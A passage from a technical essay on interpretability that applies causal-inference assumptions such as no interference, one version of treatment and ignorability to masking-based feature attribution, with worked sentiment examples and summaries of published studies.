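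Work on interference uses the same repair. In *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, Aronow and Samii (2013) analyse an experiment in which randomly chosen pupils joined a school programme against conflict, and their friends could pick up its norms from them. They index each pupil's outcome by the whole list of assignments, yᵢ(z₁, …, z_N). An "exposure mapping" groups the lists that should affect the pupil in the same way, such as all those in which the pupil stays out but a friend takes part. If the lists in each group do give the pupil the same outcome, SUTVA holds for exposures even though it fails for individual assignments.

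The number of other words that stay does not work as an exposure for "good", because with one other word the score is either 0.20 or 0.96. Whether "not" stays is a better choice, since the scores are 0.90 and 0.96 without it and 0.20 and 0.10 with it. Only the complete mask determines the score in every case. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) calls this exposure the identity mapping, which gives a unit with d neighbours 2^d levels of exposure. This would be unworkable in a school, and Aronow and Samii warn that if every assignment creates its own exposure for every unit, there is no meaningful way to estimate the average effect of an exposure. With a short review, however, the analyst can run all eight masks.

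### Interactions as differences of differences

Dasgupta and colleagues define every factorial effect as the mean of one half of a unit's potential outcomes minus the mean of the other half. The main effect of "good" is therefore the mean outcome over the masks that keep the word minus the mean over the masks that remove it. This is 0.54 − 0.45 = +0.09, which is again the Banzhaf value.

An interaction between two words is the effect of one when the other stays, minus its effect when the other is gone. For "not" and "good", with "very" removed, this is

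(0.20 − 0.40) − (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.20 − 0.40 − 0.90 + 0.50 = −0.60

Swapping the two words gives the same −0.60, so the interaction is a property of the pair. Under the factorial convention it would be −0.30, the mean of 0.20 and 0.50 minus the mean of 0.40 and 0.90. Both conventions are in use, so readers comparing published interactions need to check whether the values differ by this factor of two.

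With "very" kept, the same calculation gives 0.10 − 0.40 − 0.96 + 0.50 = −0.76. The interaction between "not" and "good" therefore also depends on "very", and the change of −0.16 is the three-way interaction.

The Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory, extends this to sets of any size. Write Y(T) for the masked response when only the features in T stay. The dividend of a set S is

w(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × Y(T)

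where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. For the full review this is 0.10 − 0.40 − 0.20 − 0.96 + 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.90 − 0.50 = −0.16. The complete list for the example is:

| Set of words | Harsanyi dividend |
|---|---|
| none | +0.50 |
| not | −0.10 |
| very | 0.00 |
| good | +0.40 |
| not, very | 0.00 |
| not, good | −0.60 |
| very, good | +0.06 |
| not, very, good | −0.16 |

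Each dividend counts only if every word in its set stays, like a logical AND. Any masked response is the sum of the dividends whose words are all present. For "very good" that is 0.50 + 0.00 + 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.96. Ren, Li and colleagues prove in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* that no other way of assigning numbers to sets gives the correct sum for every mask.

The table has eight entries, but an attribution has only three scores. With 20 features, there are more than a million dividends and only 20 scores. A method that reports one number per feature therefore needs a rule for counting the −0.60 that belongs to both "not" and "good". The Shapley value divides it between the two words and the Banzhaf value averages over contexts, but both give each word −0.30. Removal from the full input counts the −0.60 twice and the −0.16 three times, which is why those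 scores added up to −1.26 even though the review scores only 0.40 below the empty one.

The interactions can't be recovered from the scores. An additive model with effects of −0.453, −0.023 and +0.077 would have the same Shapley values as the example but no interactions. Reporting the interactions themselves instead may be practical, because Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, say that fewer than 100 sets are usually enough to approximate a network's output on every masked version of an input. However, a hundred sets is still a lot to read, and the dividends change with the replacement rule.

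### Spillover inside the network

Features interact partly because networks mix information from neighbouring parts of the input. In a convolutional image classifier, a typical filter computes its value at a pixel from that pixel and its eight neighbours. A retained pixel next to a grey patch therefore gets its value partly from the grey. Each further layer of such filters extends the patch's influence by one pixel, so after ten layers it reaches ten pixels into the retained image on every side. Ren, Zhou and colleagues point out that grey dots or black regions can also form new edges and lines, which influence the output as patterns themselves.

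Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have no such local boundary. Their attention layers compute each token's new representation as a weighted average over tokens, with weights that add up to 1. If replacing a word with a placeholder lowers the weight at that position from 0.5 to 0.2, the total weight of the other tokens rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though none of them was masked. In a graph network, each node updates itself from its neighbours' messages. Deleting an edge therefore changes the two nodes it connected in the first round of updates, their neighbours in the second, and so on outwards.

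None of this violates SUTVA when the whole input is the unit, because the model's response to the masked input already includes all of it. But the effect of removing a patch then includes the effect of the patch's outline.

Some models return an output for every location, so changing the input in one place can literally interfere with the outcome in another, as when vaccinating one child affects an unvaccinated classmate. In *Interpreting Low-level Vision Models with Causal Effect Maps*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) study networks that sharpen or clean up images. They choose a region of the output, replace input patches outside that region one at a time, and measure how the region's quality changes. Some distant patches improve the restoration and others make it worse, so access to more of the image doesn't always help. Networks that remove noise depend mostly on nearby patches. The estimand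 is this spillover, so the analysis can't assume no interference.

### Interference between separate inputs

When the whole input is the unit, no interference is a claim about separate runs of the model. Dasgupta and colleagues describe units as physical objects at a particular point in time. By that standard, running the same photograph twice gives two units, and the response on one run must not depend on anything else the computer processes alongside it or has processed before it.

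A trained model's weights are fixed, which rules out the most obvious form of dependence between inputs. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, examine experiments that treat the documents in a single training run as units. Training on one document changes the parameters that process all the others, a problem they say has received little discussion. Even with fixed weights, however, inputs in the same batch can affect one another, and software usually processes inputs in batches.

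Batch normalisation, a layer common in image classifiers, rescales internal values by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. In training mode, it computes both from the current batch. If a photograph produces an internal value of 4 and the only other image in the batch produces 2, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, so the 4 becomes +1. If the other image produces 6 instead, the 4 becomes −1. This is especially a problem in masking experiments because analysts often put many masked copies of one photograph in a batch, and the response to each copy would then depend on the masks applied to the others. Evaluation mode prevents this by using averages stored during training, but the analyst has to select it and can forget. An analyst can check for the problem by running one image in two batches of the same size with different companions. A difference larger than rounding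 error suggests that the other images are affecting the response.

**Expert capacity.** In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Some implementations cap the number of tokens an expert accepts from one batch, and tokens above the cap skip the expert or are rerouted. Whether "good" reaches its usual expert can then depend on the other texts in the batch. The software can log how many tokens exceed the cap, and if none do, there is no interference of this kind. Raising the cap far enough prevents any overflow. Running each input alone also removes the dependence on other inputs, but the input's own tokens still count toward the cap. Removing one word may therefore make room for another, which is an interaction within the unit.

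Rounding causes smaller shifts, but they are much harder to avoid. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the result of an addition can depend on its order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders and get two answers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for language models, but only one in 32-bit arithmetic. Software for graphics processors (GPUs) sets the order partly by batch size, because different orders are faster at different sizes.

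In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) compared batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size moved the internal activations by about 1% and changed the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs. Because each generated token affects the next, the outputs for 25% of inputs differed by the twentieth token. In 32-bit arithmetic, no token changed.

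An analyst who scores the probability of a fixed answer avoids this snowballing, but the probability itself is still noisy. Yuan and colleagues varied the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size together. The probability of the top token was nearly constant in 32-bit arithmetic but varied noticeably more in bfloat16. In one bfloat16 example where two runs diverged, the word "know" had a probability of 49.75% in one and 46.64% in the other. A shift of that size could account for an effect of −0.01 measured from a single pair of runs, but not for an effect of −0.30.

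Repeating the same run won't reveal whether the other inputs in a batch affect the result. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes variation between identical runs, which is uncommon in modern language models, from variation caused by the surrounding batch. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) uses a better test. It computes the same row of numbers at batch sizes from 1 to 64 and compares each result, bit by bit, with the result for the row alone. With cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication, the result differed at 11 of the 12 sizes tested.

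The simplest remedy is to hold the shape of the batch constant, filling up the last batch with dummy inputs if necessary. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rounding depends on the batch's shape and not on the contents of the other inputs, so the shape is the exposure in Aronow and Samii's terms. Holding it constant should restore SUTVA with almost no extra computation, provided that the operations treat every position in the batch alike. Most of the operations that *LLM-42* lists do, but one common method of combining results from several GPUs does not.

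When a shared server assembles the batch, users can't control it, so they need software that always adds numbers in the same order. Gond and colleagues found that one such system cut throughput by 56% when just one request in eleven required a fixed order. The newer version in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* adds a few percent to the time spent on matrix multiplication. Computing in 32 bits also removes nearly all the variation but, according to Yuan and colleagues, takes twice the memory and time of bfloat16.

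**Memory between queries.** Holland's argument about the light switch assumed that the first test doesn't affect the second. A chatbot can break that assumption. If the analyst submits "not very good" and then, in the same conversation, asks for a rating of "very good", the word "not" is still in the model's input, so the mask has removed nothing. Each mask needs a new conversation, with any memory across conversations switched off. Recurrent networks carry an internal state from one step to the next, so they need a reset before every input. The analyst can check for carryover by running the unmasked input at the beginning and end of the experiment, in batches of the same shape, and comparing the two responses.

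Serving software may also store the computations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. This should not affect the output, but Verma (2026) warns in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that it can change the generated text, so it is safer to turn it off. Batch normalisation in training mode also updates its stored averages with every batch, so a few thousand half-grey photographs can alter the model's responses even after the analyst switches to evaluation mode. The only way to undo this is to reload the original model.

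## One version of each treatment and the choice of replacement

The word "not" can be removed from a review by replacing it with a blank, replacing it with another word, or deleting it and closing the gap, and the model may respond differently to each. Removal is therefore a treatment with several versions, while keeping the word has only one. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that an individual has no unique potential outcome under a treatment with several versions.

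### Ways to remove a feature

Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, calls the grey square that Zeiler and Fergus used for occlusion an arbitrary choice and asks why they didn't use a blur instead. The main rules leave different things behind:

| Rule | What the model gets instead of the feature | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean value | A constant, such as black, grey or the average age | The constant can carry information of its own |
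| Blur | A smoothed copy of the same patch | Colours and large shapes survive |
| Noise | Random values, or the original plus random values | Added noise leaves the original partly visible |
| Placeholder token | A token that stands for a missing word | The model may never have learned what it means |
| Deletion | Nothing, and later words move up | The retained words change position |
| Attention masking | A word that no other position can read | Attention to the retained words rises |
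| Marginal draw | A value from another input, whatever stays | The combination may make no sense |
| Conditional draw | A value that occurs alongside what stays | The analyst has to know which values occur together |
| Generated infill | Another model's guess from the surroundings | The guess may restore what the analyst removed |

A constant can stand in for a missing value only if the model processes it as missing. Zero, for example, is an ordinary value for a person's capital gains but an impossible one for their cholesterol. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) rejects zero and mean values for this reason. For language models, it uses a mask token instead. In "He is a green hand", the token replaces "green" and the other words stay the same. The paper describes this as a clean way to cancel the word's meaning.

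How cleanly a mask token removes information from the input depends on the model's training. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) learned by predicting masked tokens at every position, so its mask token came to represent "no information at this position". A model trained only to predict the next word has usually not been trained with mask tokens.

Blurring a patch of clear sky barely changes it, so the model's response would barely change even if the patch mattered. Deleting a word, by contrast, also alters features that the mask retains. For example, deleting "not" from a review that begins "not very" makes "very" the first word. Attention masking keeps the other words in position, but the analyst has to block the removed word in every layer, because a single unblocked layer lets information about it into the representations of its neighbours.

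### Formulas for fixed, marginal and conditional rules

Write S for the features that a mask retains and R for those it removes, so that x_S is the retained part of the input. A fixed rule fills the gaps from one reference input b:

Yₓ(m) = f(x_S, b_R)

A marginal rule fills them from inputs X drawn at random from a dataset, and averages the model's outputs:

Yₓ(m) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

A conditional rule takes the same average over only those inputs that match the retained part:

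Yₓ(m) = E[f(x_S, X_R) given X_S = x_S]

Sarpong and Commey describe the fixed rule as a limiting case of the marginal rule, in which the dataset contains only a single reference. Using the dataset's mean as that reference doesn't generally give the same result as the marginal rule. Suppose a model outputs 1 for patients over 60 and 0 for everyone else, and half the patients in the dataset are 40 and half are 70. Replacing a patient's age with the mean of 55 gives an output of 0, while replacing it with the ages of random patients and averaging the outputs gives 0.5.

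Marginal and conditional rules also generally differ when features depend on one another in the data. Generated infill approximates a conditional draw, but a tool that generates only one infill per mask gives the result for that draw instead of the average over draws.

### Three effects of the same word

The full review "not very good" scores 0.10. In the original example, the score without "not" was 0.96, which we can now take as the response to a neutral placeholder. Suppose that deleting the word gives 0.94, and that the analyst also tries five random substitutes:

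| What replaces "not" | Score | Effect of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral placeholder | 0.96 | −0.86 |
| Nothing (deletion) | 0.94 | −0.84 |
| "really" | 0.98 | −0.88 |
| "was" | 0.95 | −0.85 |
| "film" | 0.93 | −0.83 |
| "the" | 0.92 | −0.82 |
| "never" | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Average of the five substitutes | 0.78 | −0.68 |

The placeholder and deletion have nearly the same effect. The random substitutes have a much smaller average effect because one of them is another negation, which leaves the review as negative as before. No substitute has an effect near −0.68.

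The average also depends on the probability of drawing "never", which is one in five in the table. A conditional rule would weight each word by how often it precedes "very good", which might reduce that probability to one in twenty. If the other four words share the remaining probability equally, the effect becomes −0.80.

The stand-in for one feature can also change another feature's score, and even its sign. Ren, Zhou and colleagues give an example in which part of a model's output is −1.98 × x₆ × (x₄ − 0.94), both inputs are 1, and removing x₆ always sets it to 0. When x₄ is present, retaining x₆ lowers the output by 0.12. If removing x₄ sets it to 0, retaining x₆ without x₄ raises the output by 1.86, and the Shapley value of x₆ is the average of the two effects, +0.87. If removing x₄ sets it to 0.94 instead, retaining x₆ without x₄ has no effect, and the Shapley value of x₆ is −0.06.

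They regard 0.94 as the correct replacement because it removes the interaction and gives the simplest description of the model. That is a reasonable way to define absence, but it is a choice, and someone who wants to know what happens when real inputs drop to zero needs the +0.87.

### Naming the version or stating a lottery

VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use surgery as an example. If any of three surgeons might operate and their skills differ, a patient has three potential outcomes under "surgery". They write Y(a, k) for the outcome under treatment a in version k. For a masked input this becomes Yₓ(m, k), where k is the replacement. The one-version condition requires the response to a mask to be the same for every k.

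The choice of replacement can be irrelevant to one outcome but not to another. If a review is labeled positive at a score of 0.50 or higher, the placeholder and deletion both change the label of "not very good" to positive, though they produce different scores. The analyst can check whether the choice matters by running the model on the same input with each replacement.

When versions do matter, one remedy is to treat each as a separate treatment, as with doses of a medicine, and name the version in the estimand. A study would then report the effect of "not" relative to a placeholder, −0.86. That number is exact, but it doesn't give the effect relative to deletion, and it has no counterpart in a model without that placeholder. In medicine, splitting a treatment this way can also leave too few patients per version, whereas a masking study only needs more computing time.

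The other remedy keeps the broad treatment and defines it as a lottery over versions. A patient who can choose surgery but not the surgeon needs the average over the surgeons who might operate. VanderWeele and Hernan call a treatment in one particular version a "regime", and a treatment together with a rule for assigning its versions a "policy". If π(k) is the probability of replacement k, the response to a mask under a policy is

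Yₓ(m, π) = Σ π(k) × Yₓ(m, k)

Assigning each of the five substitutes a probability of π(k) = 1/5 defines a policy. Marginal and conditional rules are also policies, and their probabilities come from data.

The result then holds only for that lottery. VanderWeele and Hernan warn that even the statement "treatment is on average better than control" refers to the current way of assigning versions, and some rarely used version of the control might still be better than every version of the treatment. Similarly, although the average effect is −0.68, replacing "not" with "never" raises the score by only 0.02.

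A lottery also takes more computation. The scores of the five substitutes have a standard deviation of 0.33. If the scores across a large vocabulary had the same spread and an analyst had to sample from it, they would need about 1,100 draws to get the standard error down to 0.01 for this one mask.

There may be several sensible lotteries for the same treatment. VanderWeele and Hernan discuss work by Taubman and colleagues on how much heart disease there would be if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. In one scenario, people who exercise less than that move up to exactly 30 minutes. In another, each of them gets a duration drawn at random from those of similar people who already exercise enough. The first resembles a fixed replacement and the second a conditional draw. Both fit the description "at least 30 minutes a day", so we can't tell from that description alone which effect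 a study measured.

If users will edit inputs in a known way, the analyst should specify that edit. For a user who will delete "not" from the review, the relevant number is −0.84. A lottery over replacements suits the vaguer question of how much the model relies on the word, as long as the study reports the lottery with the score.

### Hidden versions

Neither remedy works if the analyst doesn't know which version the software applied. Image software often subtracts the dataset's average colour before passing a photograph to the model. Setting a pixel to zero before that step makes it black, but setting it to zero afterwards makes it the average colour. Text tools can differ in a similar way. If a model splits a word into three tokens, one tool may replace them with a single placeholder and another with three, although both would record the word as removed. Only the second tool keeps the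 later words in position.

*Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates hidden versions of a treatment with invented golf data. Players who putt on the second shot finish the hole under par 10% of the time, and players who use an iron do so 1% of the time. But golfers usually putt when the ball is already on the green, where it is easier to hole with any club. The ball's position is a version of the treatment that the scorecard doesn't record.

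They summarise the resulting bias in a number K, the difference between the effect in the data and the effect of the intended intervention. Medical researchers have to judge the size of K from knowledge of the subject, but an analyst studying a model can compute it. Suppose that, according to its manual, a tool replaces a word with a placeholder, but its code deletes the word instead. If the tool's result is −0.84 and the intended effect is −0.86, K is 0.02. The analyst can find the mismatch by reading the code or inspecting the input that reaches the model.

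### Models that sample their output

A language model usually computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software then draws one at random. Someone who asks twice whether "not very good" is positive or negative may get two different answers, so a single answer can't serve as a fixed potential outcome.

Knaeble and colleagues use stochastic potential outcomes, in which the outcome under each treatment is a random variable and the effect is a difference between expected values. Consistency then requires the recorded outcomes to have the same distribution as the outcomes under the intended intervention, so two runs can give different answers without violating it.

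The analyst can avoid this randomness by reading the probabilities directly. Suppose the model answers "positive" with probability 0.10 for the full review and 0.96 when a placeholder replaces "not". The effect is −0.86, and two runs are enough to find it. If the analyst has only the answers, coded as 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the difference between one pair of runs is −1 about 86% of the time, 0 about 13% of the time and, rarely, +1. Averaging 100 answers to each version of the review estimates the effect with a standard error of about 0.04, which is too large to distinguish the effect of the placeholder from that of deletion.

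Averaging is still necessary when the software doesn't report the probabilities, or when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the second case, the probability of the final answer is a sum over every line of reasoning the model might have written, and there are too many to compute. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable but still yields only one draw. The sampling settings also belong in the estimand because they affect the probabilities. For example, a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable.

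An experiment can have both random replacements and random model answers. The average over both is a valid estimand, but the analyst needs several answers per replacement to separate the variation due to the replacement from the variation due to the model's sampling.

### Experiments on the choice of replacement

Ren, Zhou and colleagues tested how thoroughly different rules remove what a network had detected in an image. They masked random squares in 20 handwritten digits and 20 small colour photographs, then measured the total strength of the interactions that survived or newly appeared. They subtracted the strength they found in pure noise and divided by the strength in the original image, so lower ratios are better:

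| Replacement | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional draw | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned stand-ins | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Replacing masked inputs with zero was the worst rule for digits but the best of the three simple rules for photographs, so even a careful test on one dataset may not show which rule is best for another. Learned replacement values did best on both, but the procedure that found them penalises the kind of interactions that the ratio counts.

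The replacement also affects which attribution method looks best. A common test, deletion, replaces pixels in order of a method's scores and rates the method higher the faster the model's output falls. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, applied it to more than 15 attribution methods for an image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs. They varied only the replacement, using noise, a constant, shuffled pixels or an image with part of its frequency spectrum missing. The ranking of the methods changed so much that they consider the test unreliable for comparing methods, and they warn that a researcher could choose a replacement to favour a particular method.

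They prove that this happens even for a linear model, which has no interactions between features. For example, with the model 2x₁ + x₂ and the input (0.1, 0.9), setting each feature to zero lowers the output by 0.2 for x₁ and 0.9 for x₂, so x₂ matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by an average of 1.0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ matters more. Occlusion with zeros, which here measures weight times value, is optimal under the first replacement. Saliency maps, which use the model's gradient and so depend here only on the weights, are optimal under the second.

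Picard and colleagues also filled whole images with a single replacement. A neutral replacement should give every class nearly the same score, but the classifier confidently predicted some class for most of the replacements they tried. Filling gaps with a generative model didn't solve the problem either. The replacement rules that kept images closer to familiar ones removed less information.

#### Causal effect maps

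Hu and colleagues chose random replacements in their work on networks that restore images. They found a black square too abrupt for these networks, which are sensitive to small changes in brightness, and a blur too weak on plain areas. For each of an image's 1,024 patches, their causal effect maps show the average change in quality over 500 random substitutes from a library of natural photographs. Each substitute has the same defect as the image, such as noise or low resolution, so only the content changes. A positive effect means that the original patch helps more than the substitutes on average.

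To check how much the library mattered, they repeated the analysis with a second collection of photographs. For SwinIR, a network that sharpens images, the share of patches with a positive effect went from 22.9% to 23.2%, and the share with a negative effect from 18.8% to 19.9%. But when they took the substitutes from the image itself, the example they show gave a completely different map. Two broad libraries of photographs supply nearly the same distribution of replacements, while patches from a single scene have a different distribution. The similar results therefore support using either library, but the effects still depend on the choice of replacement.

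The full procedure takes 512,000 model runs per image, or about ten hours for a large network. A faster version tries three substitutes everywhere and 50 more wherever the first three made a difference. It uses about 5% of the runs, and its maps are on average 83% similar to those from the full procedure.

#### FlyHack

The clearest evidence on effect sizes comes from an experiment that replaced connections inside a network instead of parts of its input. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of the fly's neurons. Each of its 604 connections stands for all the contacts between two types of cell. Dhawan removed the connections one at a time in ten trained copies of the model and measured how much the model's estimate of motion changed. Dhawan either left the connection's signal out or replaced it with the connection's average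 signal during other films or its signal during a different motion task.

The choice of replacement changed which connections ranked as most important. On average, only 6.6 of the top 20 connections were shared by all three replacements for one behaviour, and 5.3 for the other.

These measurements covered every connection, so Dhawan could use them to test a faster method, edge attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from the network's gradients. The method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true effects of substituting the average signal when it also assumed that substitution, but only 0.13 when it assumed that a removed connection would carry no signal. The correlation was still 0.13 among the strongest connections, so shuffling among hundreds of negligible ones doesn't fully explain the low figure.

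The mismatched scores were much better at picking out the important connections. A connection from the true top 20 outscored one from outside it 93% of the time, compared with 97% for the matched scores. Dhawan concludes that effect sizes are meaningful only for the intervention an attribution was built for. A rank correlation tests only the order of the effects, but if the order is wrong, the sizes can't all be right. The experiment covers one architecture and no input masks, but the reasoning should also apply to masks, because a removed patch needs a replacement just as a removed connection does.

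Dhawan also tried replacing each signal with its own average over the film being tested. In 16 of 20 cases, a search with this replacement seemed to find tiny circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour, with a median of 4.5 connections. Only three of those circuits contained any path from the light receptors to the output. The rest worked because the replacement signals still carried information about the film. Filling an image patch with its own average colour has the same weakness, since a patch of sky stays blue.

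## Ignorability when the analyst chooses the masks

An analyst who can't run the model on every possible mask has to sample them, and the scores depend on how the analyst picks the sample. Ignorability fails when a person or a program picks masks because of the outputs they produce, as it did in the drug trial when a doctor rather than a lottery chose the patients.

### Masks from a random number generator

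Write M for the mask that the analyst runs. Ignorability requires M to be independent of the whole table of masked responses, given the input:

M ⊥ (Yₓ(m) for every m), given x

Masks drawn by a random number generator satisfy ignorability for any network, because the generator has no access to the network. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) glosses "randomly" as "without any information", which is the property we need. The analyst can still let the mask probabilities depend on x, for instance by keeping faces more often than background. But if a tool keeps "good" in most masks of positive reviews and in few masks of negative ones, pooling the runs would mix the effect of the word with the difference between the reviews, so the analyst has to compare runs within each review first.

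With one input and one trained network, the network's responses to the masks are constants. Everything is independent of a constant, so even a hand-picked mask seems to satisfy ignorability. The condition has content only if we ask what would have happened with a different network. If we retrained the model and its responses changed, the random number generator would still draw each mask with the same probability, but a search for the most damaging mask would probably return a different one.

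*Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (2021) already treats a change to the text as the treatment and the model's prediction as the outcome. It uses the logic of a randomised trial to deal with confounding by latent features of the text.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, get ignorability without randomising anything. They wrap a frozen network in a second one that computes a vector for each human concept, such as "climb" for an aircraft or "has yellow belly" for a bird, and then computes the output from those vectors alone. They argue that ignorability holds "by construction" because the input can affect the output only through the concepts. Much the same is true of a masked input. The network receives nothing else, so no hidden variable can separately affect the output, as the severity of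 an illness can affect a patient's outcome.

Rountree and colleagues also describe attribution by removal as generally correlational, arguing that a changed prediction doesn't establish causal responsibility. This seems too strong when the masks are random. The change is then a causal effect of the mask under the chosen replacement rule, though it may not be the effect the user had in mind.

### Features that travel together

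Ignorability concerns the mask as a whole, so whether one feature is masked can depend on which others are. But a simple difference of means between the runs that kept "good" and the runs that removed it is fair only if the distribution of masks over the other words is the same in both groups.

Suppose the generator keeps "not" half the time and "good" half the time, but gives the two words the same fate in 90% of masks, while "very" has its own fair coin. Averaging over "very", the review "not very good" then gives:

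| Words kept, ignoring "very" | Share of masks | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 45% | 0.15 |
| "good" only | 5% | 0.93 |
| "not" only | 5% | 0.40 |
| neither | 45% | 0.50 |

The mean score with "good" is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.228. Without it, the mean is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.490. The naive effect of "good" is therefore −0.262, although its average effect is +0.09 when independent fair coin flips decide which words to keep. Nine in ten of the runs that keep "good" also keep "not", so the naive estimate attributes to "good" a drop in score that "not" causes. Running more masks drawn the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

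Stratifying on "not" fixes this. The effect of "good" is 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.25 among masks that keep "not" and 0.93 − 0.50 = +0.43 among masks that remove it. Each group contains half the masks, so the average effect is +0.09. The same adjustment reversed Medicine A's lead over Medicine B.

With 50 features there are too many strata, but the analyst can weight the runs instead. Independent fair coins would give each of the eight masks a probability of 0.125. The correlated generator gives 0.225 to each of the four masks in which "not" and "good" agree and 0.025 to each of the others. Dividing 0.125 by the actual probability gives weights of 0.56 and 5, and the weighted means are 0.54 with "good" and 0.45 without it, a difference of +0.09. The analyst's own code sets these probabilities, whereas investigators in a clinic have to estimate them from records. Weighting adds noise, because each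 run with a rare mask counts nine times as much as a run with a common one.

Regression is less dependable. A linear regression on all three words gives +0.09 in this example only because "good" varies equally in both strata. If the generator kept "good" in 90% of the masks with "not" and in 50% of those without it, the coefficient would be +0.25. The regression gives more weight to the stratum where "good" varies more, so when words interact, it doesn't recover the effect under independent coin flips.

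Correlated masks can arise unintentionally. RISE draws a coarse grid and enlarges it to the size of the photograph, so neighbouring pixels are usually kept or masked together, and a pixel's score partly reflects its neighbours. Another natural generator first draws how many words to keep, with equal chances for 0, 1, 2 and 3, and then draws which ones. The contexts it produces for "good" have exactly the Shapley probabilities, but the difference of means over its masks is −0.073, while the Shapley value is +0.077. The two differ because masks that keep "good" tend to keep more words overall, which makes them more likely to keep "not". Paired differences avoid this problem by comparing outputs with and without "good" in the same context.

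### Masks that a search has chosen

Many methods look for one mask instead of averaging over many. Sarpong and Commey describe two such methods by Fong and Vedaldi. The first minimises the model's output plus penalties on the mask's size and roughness. The second fixes the mask's area and looks for the mask with the largest effect on the output.

Such a search can give a correct result. Searching for the single word whose removal most raises the score of "not very good" finds "not", and removing it does raise the score from 0.10 to 0.96. Selection bias arises when we treat this highest score as typical.

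If the scores of 1,000 masks are normally distributed with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.05, the best mask will score about 0.66. If the variation comes from random replacements or sampled answers, a second run of that mask will score about 0.50. If it comes from how the network responds to different masks, the mask will score 0.66 every time, but we still can't attribute an effect of 0.16 to the features in it, because other masks that share most of those features may score close to 0.50.

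An adaptive search can also bias plain averages. Suppose a language model classifies a masked review as positive half the time, and the search queries it a second time only if the first answer was "positive". Half the time the search records a single negative answer, for an average of 0. A quarter of the time it records two positives, for an average of 1, and a quarter of the time one of each, for an average of 0.5. The expected average is 0.375, although the true probability is 0.5. The second answers alone do average 0.5, because whether they are recorded depends only on the first answer.

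Analysts usually solve this by using the search only to choose a feature or set of features. They then freeze that choice and estimate the effect with fresh random masks of all the other features. Significance tests need the same separation between choosing and testing.

If discarding the search's own runs would waste too much computation, the software can randomise each step and log the probability of the mask it draws, given the results so far. The analyst then weights each run by the inverse of that probability. Earlier outputs can influence the probabilities, but every relevant mask must have a nonzero probability. A greedy search breaks this rule at every step because it gives every mask except the current best a probability of zero.

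### Selectors that encode the answer

Some methods, such as L2X and INVASE, train a network to choose the mask. They jointly train a selector, which produces a mask for each input, and a predictor, which predicts the label from the features the mask keeps. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, applied L2X to handwritten digits and limited the mask to keeping one of the 784 pixels in each image. The predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from that one pixel.

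No single pixel contains that much information about a digit. The selector had classified the digit and signalled the class through the position of the pixel it kept. The predictor had learned which position stood for which digit. The paper proves that training rewards this. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on mask size keeps at most one feature. In causal terms, the mask depends on the outcome. The inputs for which the selector keeps a given pixel mostly belong to one class, so the high accuracy among them doesn't measure what the pixel contributes.

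The remedy is to break the link between mask and class. Their evaluator, EVAL-X, learns to predict the label from masks in which a fair coin decides the fate of each feature, so positions carry no information about the class during its training. They also propose a selector, REAL-X, whose predictor learns from random masks in the same way. On the digits, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
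|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. Two radiologists also ranked the study's four methods on 50 chest X-rays, judging whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X came first with an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

However, random masks in training don't remove every dependence. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) built images with colours on the left and two animal pictures on the right, where the colour determines which picture sets the label. When they limited REAL-X to one of four patches, it always kept the picture that set the label, so a user would see a dog and not know that the colour determined which picture to use.

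They call an explanation "encoding" if the choice of features predicts the label beyond what the values of those features predict. An explanation that keeps features v with values a is free of encoding if

P(label given that the explanation chose v, and values a) = P(label given values a)

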